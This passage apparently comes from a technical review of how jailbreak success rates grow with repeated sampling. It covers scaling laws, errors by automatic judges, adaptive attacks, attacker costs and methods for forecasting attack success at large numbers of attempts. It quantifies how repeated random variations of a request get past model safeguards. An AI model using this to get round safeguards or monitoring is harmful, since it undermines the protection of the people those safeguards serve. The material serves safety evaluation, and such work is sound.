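Halder and colleagues think that whether the curve follows a power law depends on the strength of the attack relative to the safeguards. Under attack, an OpenAI model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 still followed an approximate power law, while the weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed from it substantially. They explain this with a simplified model from statistical physics in which possible answers form clusters, some unsafe. An attack makes the unsafe clusters more likely. A weak attack leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, but a strong one gives every request a noticeable chance of an unsafe answer.

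Mathematically, any minimum p above zero must eventually produce an exponential fall. It is harder to show that a bend in a measured curve comes from such a minimum.

### Does the exponent keep rising?

Marco Biroli of the University of Chicago gives a different account in *Escaping Alignment*. In Biroli's model, a harmful answer has to get over a barrier. One part of the barrier depends on the request and another part on the random variation of it, and the chance of success is

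$$e^{-\alpha-\eta/T}$$

where α is the request's part, η is the variation's part and T is the temperature. Averaging over the variations gives the p of the request. Biroli defines its overall barrier as E = −log p, so a barrier of 4.6 means a p of 1% and a barrier of 6.9 means a p of 0.1%.

Across requests, the barriers roughly follow a bell curve, which makes p roughly log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve). Very small values of p are therefore much rarer than under a Beta distribution. For the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli's fit has an average barrier of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. This puts p below 1% for about 45% of requests, below 0.1% for 7.7%, and below 0.01% for 0.3%. The first tenfold drop in the threshold divides the share of requests by about 6 and the second by about 25, whereas under a power law the two factors would be equal. Each tenfold increase in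 attempts therefore divides the failure rate by a larger factor than the one before, and the exponent grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N.

To test this, Biroli tried randomly varied requests from AdvBench on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The basic test used up to 100 variations of each request and up to 300 answers to each variation. Only the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct also had a run of 10,000 variations with one answer each, on 400 requests. Biroli tested the other three models on 100 requests. Two automatic judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, scored the answers of the two Qwen models.

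For the 7-billion-parameter model, the exponent rose steadily. The table gives its value at each point along the curve of failure rates.

| Attempts | Measured, Granite judge | Measured, HarmBench judge | Biroli's model, HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

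This is the best evidence against a fixed exponent. With a Beta distribution, the exponent also rises at first but then levels off, which it shows no sign of doing here. Fitting the original formula to the first 100 attempts gives exponents of only 0.13 to 0.28 over the same range. Biroli also predicted the failure rate beyond 100 attempts more accurately than a fitted Beta distribution could. Still, 3,000 attempts are too few to rule out that the exponent levels off later.

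Biroli also found signs of the barriers inside the models. A linear readout of the 3-billion-parameter model's internal state, taken before it answered, explained 69% of the differences in success between variations of a request. This supports the theory's account of variations. But with one answer per variation, the exponent depends only on how p differs between requests, so the readout doesn't show that p is log-normally distributed.

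### Why a short list of requests can mislead

If the list of requests is finite and no request is impossible, every such curve eventually becomes exponential. The average failure rate is a sum of exponentials, one per request. Once N is well above 1/p for the hardest request, that request accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, and the curve follows that request's exponential. Biroli argues that this could explain the crossover that Halder and colleagues reported.

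For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored by Granite, the crossover came early. The hardest of the 400 requests had a p of nearly 1%, and the curve departed from Biroli's prediction after about 111 attempts, which is 1/p for that request. The exponent then rose from about 2 to about 100. When Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the requests, larger subsets departed from the prediction later, as expected if the number of requests caused the crossover.

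The judge may be another cause. Biroli checked 500 of this model's answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. In a sample from the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful, so false alarms made up most of the apparent p of about 1% on these requests. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of answers raises the measured p of every request to at least 1%, which produces the same exponential factor that Halder and colleagues attribute to the attack. They used a single automatic judge for their main comparisons, so false alarms might have produced some of their crossover too.

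Judges can also miss harmful answers. In Biroli's check, 3 of 96 answers that both judges had passed as harmless were partially harmful. Both judges passed nearly all of the 4 million answers in that run. If the same rate held across them, the missed harmful answers would outnumber the ones that either judge caught by about four to one. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the true p of the hardest requests could be quite different from the measured one.

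### What the data can decide

When small open models were tested with random variations of requests, the results fit Biroli's account better. The exponent rose well before any single request dominated the average, and the crossover moved when the number of requests changed. This evidence doesn't refute Halder and colleagues, because they used attacks that improve step by step, which Biroli's model does not cover. Such an attack could give every request a real minimum p even if random variation does not.

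Repeating Halder and colleagues' attacks with many more requests of the same kind and a more accurate judge could separate the two explanations. If the attack creates a real minimum p, the crossover should settle at about the same N as the list of requests grows. If the crossover appears because the original list is too short, it should move to larger N. Based on Biroli's fitted values for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a list ten times as long would move the crossover to an N about three times as large.

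No experiment can show how a curve continues indefinitely. According to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), n attempts per task determine only n moments of the distribution of p (the averages of p, p², p³ and so on), even with an unlimited number of tasks. Different distributions can share those moments but give different curves beyond n attempts. Suppose two sets differ only in 1% of their tasks, which are impossible in the first set and have a p of one in a million in the second. After 10,000 attempts, the overall failure rates differ by only about 0.01 percentage points. After a million, 1% of all tasks remain unsolved in the first set and about 0.37% in the second.

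The same uncertainty applies to the flat curves on very hard mathematics. Measuring the easier tasks more precisely would not reduce it because, as Kazdan and colleagues point out, whether a task has a p of 25% or 75% makes almost no difference to the curve at large N.

### What an exponent describes

An exponent depends on the model, the tasks, the attack and the judge, because all four affect the distribution of p near zero. It therefore doesn't measure only how robust or capable the model is, though it is sometimes treated that way.

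The exponent depends on the model. In the Pythia family, larger models had higher exponents. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) offers a possible reason, using a simple linear model that can be solved exactly. In that model, the exponent is the smaller of two numbers. The first reflects the model's errors and rises with more training data, while the second reflects randomness in the tasks that training cannot remove. The exponent therefore grows with training until it reaches the second number. Simulations agreed with this, and Levi saw similar behaviour in tests with ambiguous images and grade-school mathematics.

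In Biroli's tests, the typical p was about 49% for the Qwen2.5-7B base model and about 1.2% for the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The training also made p vary much more from request to request, and this spread helps determine the exponent.

The choice of tasks can create or remove a power law, as the example with the hardest 1% showed. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because people who build tests aim for a spread of difficulty, neither too easy nor too hard. They also suggest that researchers pay more attention to results with a striking pattern. If so, a set of requests chosen for another purpose, such as those real attackers care about, might well produce a power law with a different exponent, or no power law at all.

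Biroli's fits to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model show how much the exponent depends on the attack and the judge. Scored by Granite, the exponent at 100 attempts works out at about 0.2 for the weakest random variation tested and about 2.3 for the strongest. Changing only the judge has a similar effect. For the same set of answers, produced with the variation strength used in the main tests, the exponent at 100 attempts is about 2.4 with Granite and about 0.2 with the stricter HarmBench classifier. Granite flagged 4.4% of those answers as harmful and HarmBench 0.3%. False alarms inflate the Granite figures, and someone who knew only the exponent could mistake those false alarms for a weakness in the model's safeguards.

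## Where does the parallel between solving tasks and breaking safeguards fail?

Coverage and the attack success rate are calculated the same way, but a success differs in value between the two. Someone solving problems has to pick out the right answer from many wrong ones, which is easy with a proof checker but can be very hard without one. An attacker often has to do the same with less help, and each failed attempt may also alert the defender. Judges' errors can inflate both kinds of result, but they distort tests of safeguards more, because those tests have no answer key.

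### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

When a program can check every answer, as with Lean proofs, a user can turn coverage directly into solved problems. Mathematical word problems have no such checker. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 answers per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of picking one answer without knowing the solution: taking the most common final answer (majority voting), taking the answer scored highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and combining the two. Over the same range, the largest gain from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

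Majority voting misses rare right answers, because an answer that appears five times in 10,000 attempts never wins the vote. A reward model could find such an answer in principle, but would have to rank it above thousands of wrong ones. A better verifier would have valid solutions to find. When researchers read the reasoning behind 105 right answers to grade-school problems, more than 90% of it was sound.

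Later selection methods do better on some tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers into one score. Picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, though with a larger Llama model and a different sample of MATH problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same method reached only about 43%, while a single call to a judge model reached 46% to 49%.

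More attempts can make the chosen answer worse. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that neither majority voting nor picking the highest-scoring answer is guaranteed to improve as the number of attempts, N, grows. With an imperfect scorer, a larger batch is more likely to contain a wrong answer that scores very well. Their method discards rare answers before comparing scores, which stops performance from degrading as N grows, but it may also discard a rare right answer.

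### How a verifier's errors limit success

A verifier can reject right answers or accept wrong ones, and the two errors affect repeated sampling very differently. Rejecting right answers is common. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that CodeContests itself lists as correct, and at least one of these solutions failed for 35 of 122 problems. But a verifier that rejects half of the right answers halves p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, so doubling the number of attempts roughly makes up for it.

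More attempts cannot make up for accepting wrong answers, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out. Iyengar has since given an exact formula. Suppose that the verifier accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and that the user submits one of the accepted answers at random. The chance of submitting a right answer after N attempts is

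$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),\qquad s=\tau p+f(1-p)$$

Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts a given attempt. The factor in brackets is the chance that it accepts at least one of the N attempts, which approaches 100% as N grows. The fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are right. It does not depend on N, so it is the ceiling that the product approaches. The table gives this ceiling for a verifier that never rejects a right answer.

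| p | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

The ceiling is lowest for the hardest tasks, which are the ones a large N adds to coverage. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts mainly adds tasks that a single attempt solves between about 0.01% and 0.1% of the time. If the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of answers, most of the answers it accepts for those tasks are wrong.

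Stroebl and colleagues tested this with HumanEval, the Python problems first used for Codex. They selected programs using its original tests, then checked whether those programs were correct using a much larger set of tests. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's success rate with a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them match it.

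Iyengar instead measured the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, and found that it rises with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though a short list of tests is less likely to catch each one.

The ceiling matters less when N is small. According to Iyengar's analysis, the loss from false acceptances is at most N times the average f. If f is 0.1%, the loss after ten attempts is at most one percentage point.

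### The attacker has no answer key

Published attack success rates mostly measure whether a model complied, and a compliant answer can be wrong. Hughes and colleagues counted incomplete answers as successes, and labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) could mark an answer as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. These are reasonable ways to test whether a model refuses, but they do not show that an attacker got an answer that works.

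Some harmful answers are easy to check, since an attacker who asked for a program can run it. Checking others would take expertise or an expensive trial. An attacker who can't do either kind of check has the same problem as Brown and colleagues' selection methods, which is to pick out a right answer from a set that may include one. If 30% of compliant answers are right, ten of them include at least one right answer 97% of the time (assuming independence), but the attacker still doesn't know which answers are right.

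So it matters how accurate a model is after a successful jailbreak. Answers to harmful questions are hard to grade, even for people. For *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, jailbroke them, and compared their answers with the known solutions. One jailbreak cut accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%, while others that overcame the refusals about as often barely reduced accuracy.

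This protection is shrinking. In an Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured their accuracy on five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible, and just 2% under the strongest attack. One reason for the gap is that many jailbreaks disguised the question, and the weaker models often failed to decode it. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on such losses when arguing that a model is safe.

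Some attackers would lose more performance than the study reports, for two reasons. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and reported the most accurate, which an attacker without an answer key couldn't identify. The questions were also multiple-choice, so the model could get some right by guessing. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average.

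An attacker who gets past the safeguards of a very capable model may not need to recognise a right answer to a single factual question, because the first compliant answer is probably right. The first compliant answer is less likely to be right when the attacker asks for a long procedure. If each of ten steps has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole procedure is right only about 35% of the time.

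### Judges that report harm where there is none

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one answer in 1,000. After 1,000 attempts at a request, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. A test that stops at the first flagged answer would measure an attack success rate of 63%, even though the safeguards never failed. After 10,000 attempts, the rate would be over 99.9%.

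In practice, false alarms are less evenly spread, with many on some requests and hardly any on others, but the effect can still be large. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The attack success rate was zero with one answer per request. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% according to a judge that only checked for the absence of standard refusal phrases, and 50% according to a model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

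*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the strongest evidence that repeated sampling accumulates false alarms. An automatic judge had flagged as harmful 6,642 answers from four open models under several attacks, but people agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged answers that are truly harmful sharply lowers the rates for random variation.

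That correction suits a run that stops at its first flagged answer, but it overcorrects when a request produces many flagged answers. If 22% of flagged answers are truly harmful and the errors are independent, ten flagged answers will include at least one harmful answer 92% of the time. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) makes a correction of this kind. Success rates still fell considerably in some settings, but repeated sampling remained much more effective than a single attempt, and false alarms often affected it less than they affected a single attempt. False alarms matter most for requests with only one or two flagged answers in thousands. Biroli's hand check of the hardest requests showed how unreliable those flags can be.

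Hughes and colleagues checked flagged answers by hand to catch false alarms. Larger studies often use more judges instead. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used five models from different companies to judge every apparent success and counted it only if at least four classified it as harmful. Between 15.5% and 93.8% of apparent successes met this threshold, depending on the attack and the model. One judge confirmed 20.0% of the apparent successes, and another confirmed 66.5%.

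Which model looks safest can depend on how many judges have to agree. The table gives the share of 15,652 attack runs that succeeded against each of three Claude models.

| Judges who must agree | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
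| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 did best under every rule, but whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 ranked higher depended on the rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that many conclusions about which system is safer are based on success rates that are not comparable.

Another remedy is to ask the same judge several times. *The Great Pretender* (2026) notes that a judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, and counts a jailbreak only if every verdict is "harmful". This removes random errors but not consistent ones, which Iyengar's data suggest are common. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judge models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7%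 to 53.4%. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine verdicts improved the final result by 4.8 points with 64 answers per question.

None of these remedies finds harmful answers that the first judge missed. Franco found that about a fifth of the confirmed successes began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the requested content. A judge that reads only the opening would label them harmless.

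False positives also do different harm in the two cases. A programmer may use a faulty program that passes the tests. If a judge mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, the safeguards look weaker than they are, but attackers gain nothing.

### What a failed attempt costs

A failed attempt at a mathematics problem wastes little more than computing time if the verifier rejects it, but a wrong answer that passes does further harm. Stroebl and colleagues ignored computing costs, counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and gave various penalties to faulty programs that passed the original tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. The easy problems were soon solved, and on the remaining ones a program that passed was more likely to be faulty. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all.

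An attacker who acts on a wrong answer may also waste money or get injured. But the attacker runs an additional risk of being suspended, because the company that runs the model can see failed requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only open models, partly because sending harmful queries to commercial ones often got researchers' accounts suspended.

The risk of losing access has the same mathematical effect as a faulty verifier. If every failed attempt has a 1% chance of ending the attack, a request with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt eventually succeeds only about 9% of the time, however many attempts the attacker plans. This limit doesn't apply to someone running an open model on their own computer.

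### Would the same input work again?

A correct proof stays correct, but an input that breaks a safeguard once will often fail when it is sent again. Hughes and colleagues sent inputs that had produced harmful answers another 100 times each. On average, the inputs worked about 20% of the time, with 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. Text inputs worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At temperature 0, most inputs either kept working or kept failing.

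An attack that works only some of the time can still be useful to the attacker, because a harmful answer needs to appear only once and can then be saved. But the inconsistency makes reported attacks harder for the defender to verify. If a reported input works 20% of the time, five attempts to reproduce it will all fail about a third of the time, so five refusals don't show that the report was wrong.

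It also matters for how testers use their attempts. Suppose one random variation in 1,000 works 30% of the time and the others never work. A test that tries a new random variation on each of 1,000 attempts has a 26% chance of finding a harmful answer. A test that picks one variation and sends it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance, because its attempts all depend on the same initial choice and so are not independent. The single-task formula, with p equal to 0.03%, applies to the first test but greatly overstates the second test's chance of success.

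The parallel does hold in one respect, since on both sides the hard cases are largely the same for different models. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each took, and the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. The exception was the model defended with circuit breakers, whose ranking had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the others. On MATH, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B. Splitting attempts between these two models added 1.6 points, but would have added about 5 if their failures had been independent.

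### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

If someone learns from each failure, every attempt has its own probability, and the chance of at least one success becomes

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_N)$$

If p starts at 1% and doubles after each failure, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 28%, compared with 5% if p stays at 1%. A curve that Brown and colleagues measured with isolated attempts is little help in predicting how often a programmer succeeds after reading the error messages from earlier attempts. For the same reason, a curve from random variation is little help in predicting the success of an attacker who studies the refusals.

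Franco's results seem to show that attacks work far more often when they learn from refusals. When another model rewrote the request in response to refusals, the most successful method worked in 8.5% of runs against Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Claude Fable 5. Fixed alterations of the request worked 0.17% and 0.04% of the time against the same two models.

But the comparison used unequal numbers of attempts. Each fixed alteration got one try per request, while a single run of one of the learning attacks could include up to 96 rewritten requests. Many successes also came before the attacks had much feedback to learn from. Against Fable 5, 247 of the leading method's 477 successes came at its first step. Rewording by a capable model may explain more of the advantage than feedback does. To separate the two, Franco would have to let the attacking model rewrite each request as many times without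 seeing the refusals.

The defender can also learn, whereas a math problem doesn't get harder when someone fails to solve it. If the first attempt had a 1% chance of success and a company's response to suspicious requests halved that chance after every failure, the chances for all attempts would add up to 2%. Even with unlimited attempts, an attacker would have less than a 2% chance of ever succeeding.

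## Can a small test predict what happens after many more attempts?

A small test can predict the success rate at about ten times as many attempts, provided the later attempts resemble those in the test. In the most thorough check so far, 100 attempts per request predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts to within 1.7 percentage points on average. Longer forecasts depend on very hard requests, and a small test provides little information about those. Checking a longer forecast also requires running the attempts it was meant to avoid.

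### What zero successes prove

Suppose that n attempts at a request all fail. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate p is about 3/n. The 3 is −ln(0.05), which is 2.996, rounded up. If p were above the bound, n attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. After 1,000 failed attempts the bound is 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed.

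| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of success in 10,000 further attempts at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3% |

To be 95% confident that an attacker with N attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, an evaluator needs about 58 × N attempts with no successes. For an attacker with 10,000 attempts, that is roughly 580,000 test attempts per request.

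A request's record of no successes is weaker evidence when the evaluator has tested many requests and looks only at the ones with no successes. If all 159 requests in a test had a p of 0.3%, about eight of them would still have no successes in 1,000 attempts. The evidence is also weaker if the judge misses some harmful answers. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The bound is a worst case, and the likely value of p can be much lower. In the earlier example of a Beta distribution with α = 0.3 and β = 1, requests that don't succeed in any of 1,000 attempts have an average p of about 0.03%, a tenth of the bound. To make a best guess about one request, an evaluator has to know how p varies among similar requests, which the better forecasting methods estimate.

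### Extending a straight line

The oldest method uses the formula −log(success) ≈ aN^(−b). Taking logarithms again turns it into a straight line:

$$\log(-\log(\text{success}))\approx\log a-b\log N$$

The evaluator calculates the success rate at every N up to the size of the test, plots the points on these axes, fits a line by least squares and extends it to larger N. Kazdan and colleagues list four faults in this kind of fit.

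Least squares works best when the points are independent and equally noisy, and the points on this curve are neither. They aren't independent because they all come from the same batch of answers. For a single task with both successes and failures, the estimate at one N determines the estimates at every other N, so 100 points on the curve hold far less information than 100 separate measurements. The noise also varies with N. For a task with p = 1% and a batch of 100 answers, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1 percentage point at N = 1 and 48 percentage points at N = 100.

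The other two concern the power law. Some sets of tasks don't follow one, and those that do may follow it only at large N. Suppose the failure rate is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.2. The first term starts out larger but shrinks faster, so the second dominates at large N. A line on logarithmic axes through the failure rates at 1 and 10 attempts predicts a rate of about 0.05% at 10,000 attempts. The true rate is 1.6%, about 29 times higher.

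Kazdan and colleagues found that straight-line forecasts often rose above 100%. This can happen because the line printed in their paper relates the logarithm of coverage itself to log N. The double-logarithm version can't exceed 100%, but it also has all four faults.

### Fitting the spread of difficulty

The beta-binomial model avoids fitting a line to the curve. It assumes that each task's p comes from a Beta distribution and works directly with the number of successes per task. If a task has C successes in n attempts, the model gives that result a probability of

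$$\binom{n}{C}\frac{B(C+\alpha,\;n-C+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B(x, y) is Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). A computer multiplies these probabilities over all the tasks and searches for the α and β that make the product largest. The exact formula for the average failure rate under a Beta distribution then gives the forecast for any N.

The beta-binomial model's main advantage is that it can predict later successes on tasks that had none in the small test. A naive forecast uses each task's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a task with 0 successes in 100 attempts has a predicted chance of success of zero, however large N is. In the beta-binomial model, the same record only makes a small p more likely. With α = 0.3 and β = 1, the model predicts that half of the tasks that fail 100 times will succeed at least once in the next 900 attempts.

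*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) expresses the two parameters more intuitively as an average success rate and a correlation between attempts at the same task. The correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). It is 0 when every task has the same p, and 1 when each task either always succeeds or always fails, so retries are useless. A test with one attempt per task measures only the average, so it can't be extrapolated this way, even if it covers thousands of tasks.

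Kazdan and colleagues compared the methods on existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering mathematics, programming and harmful requests. They applied each method to a small part of the data and compared its forecasts for 10 to 1,000 attempts with the full records. The beta-binomial forecasts came closest. An earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts the estimated values of p into bins before fitting a distribution, consistently underestimated success at large N. On simulated tasks, it put too much weight on values of p near zero.

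They also changed how the attempts are shared out. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and among equals to the one with the fewest attempts. Easy tasks, whose exact p hardly matters, soon drop out. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues show that the ideal number of attempts at a task is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2N-1}}$$

This is largest when p is 1/(2N). For a forecast at 1,000 attempts, a task with a p of 0.05% should get about 29 times as many attempts as one with a p of 0.5%.

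On simulated tasks, the new rule helped most when a few tasks were very hard and many were easy. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues could not clearly separate the rule's benefit from the benefit of the better fit. The rule also assumes that no task is impossible. If one is, it will eventually be the only task without a success, and every remaining attempt will go to it.

### Starting from a measured point

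*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, by Feng, Liu and colleagues, adds a simple improvement for harmful requests. For large N, the failure rate under a Beta distribution is a constant times N^(−α). Dividing the failure rate at N by the one at n removes the constant, which leaves

$$\text{ASR@}N\approx1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

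Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator because the forecast starts from a success rate measured in the test. Only the exponent α comes from the beta-binomial fit. If the overall level of the Beta distribution is slightly wrong, the measured rate corrects it.

Suppose 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5. The failure rate therefore falls from 60% to about 30% after 1,000 attempts and 15% after 10,000, giving success rates of about 70% and 85%.

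The same formula can be solved for the number of attempts that would reach a given success rate, but that answer is far more sensitive to α:

| α | Success at 1,000 attempts | Success at 10,000 attempts | Attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62% | 76% | 25 million |
| 0.3 | 70% | 85% | 400,000 |
| 0.4 | 76% | 90% | 50,000 |

(The paper says at one point that a small α means success grows quickly. Its own formula shows the opposite.)

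To test the estimator, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests. They used three automated attacks, two models and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. They then drew 100 attempts per request from these records and predicted the attack success rate at 1,000. The anchored estimator was off by 1.66 percentage points on average and the naive forecast by 12.04. These are the results for randomly varied requests:

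| Model | Judge | Measured at 1,000 | Naive forecast | Anchored forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |

The average error of 1.66 points makes the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they are, because in several of the 12 combinations nearly every request had succeeded by 1,000 attempts, which left little room for error. The error was larger in the second row above, where the forecast was that 17.5% of requests would still fail and only 11.4% did.

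The anchored forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. Underestimating is the more dangerous error in a safety test. Feng and colleagues don't explain the bias, but an exponent that keeps rising with N, as in *Escaping Alignment*, would produce it.

For a fixed total number of attempts, testing more requests with fewer attempts at each can improve the estimate. With about 800 attempts in total, ten attempts at each of 80 requests gave an average error of 2.98 points, compared with 3.46 for 20 attempts at each of 40 requests. Five attempts at each of 159 requests gave 3.42. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests, which is many more requests than most public lists of harmful requests contain.

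Feng and colleagues also predicted, from 200 attempts per request, how many attempts it would take to reach 95% success. In the three cases they report, the predictions were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These extrapolations are very short, so they give little support to an estimate like the 400,000 in the example.

### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

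Which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues' fits for GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, imply that one automated attack succeeded on about 27% of first attempts and random variation on about 15%. Random variation was ahead by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded with 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other attack.

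The fitted exponents (α) explain the reversal. They were 0.37 for random variation and 0.16 for the other attack, which did very well on some requests and almost never worked on others. In the Beta model, the attack with the larger α always reaches a higher success rate after enough attempts, however far behind it starts.

The ranking of models can change in the same way. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without altering the wording. For each request, they compared one answer, made by always choosing the highest-scoring token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

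| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single answer | Requests with a harmful answer, 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the random answers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but Qwen looked safer after about 1,000 answers per request. A single automatic judge scored all the answers, so false alarms may have inflated the right-hand column. Even so, a claim that one model is safer than another is incomplete unless it states the number of attempts.

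### The riskiest of many different queries

Forecasts of repeated attempts start from a fixed list of requests. A company releasing a model has a related problem, because its users will send far more *different* queries than any test contains, and a few may be unusually likely to produce a harmful answer. Anthropic researchers (Jones, Tong and colleagues) developed a method to forecast how likely the riskiest queries are to do so.

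A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A forecast for repeated attempts at a fixed list depends on the requests with the smallest p, because they determine how the curve continues. When the number of different queries grows instead, most of the danger comes from those with the largest p.

The method has five steps:

1. Measure p for each query in the test.
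2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Rank the scores and estimate how rare each one is. With 1,000 queries, the highest score counts as one in 1,001, the second highest as two in 1,001, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of their rarity.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold becomes nearly linear in the threshold once the threshold is high enough.

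Suppose the line gives a p of 0.01% for the riskiest query in 100 and 0.1% for the riskiest in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −log p by 0.75. The forecast p for the riskiest query is therefore 0.56% in 10,000 queries, 2.1% in 100,000 and 5.4% in a million.

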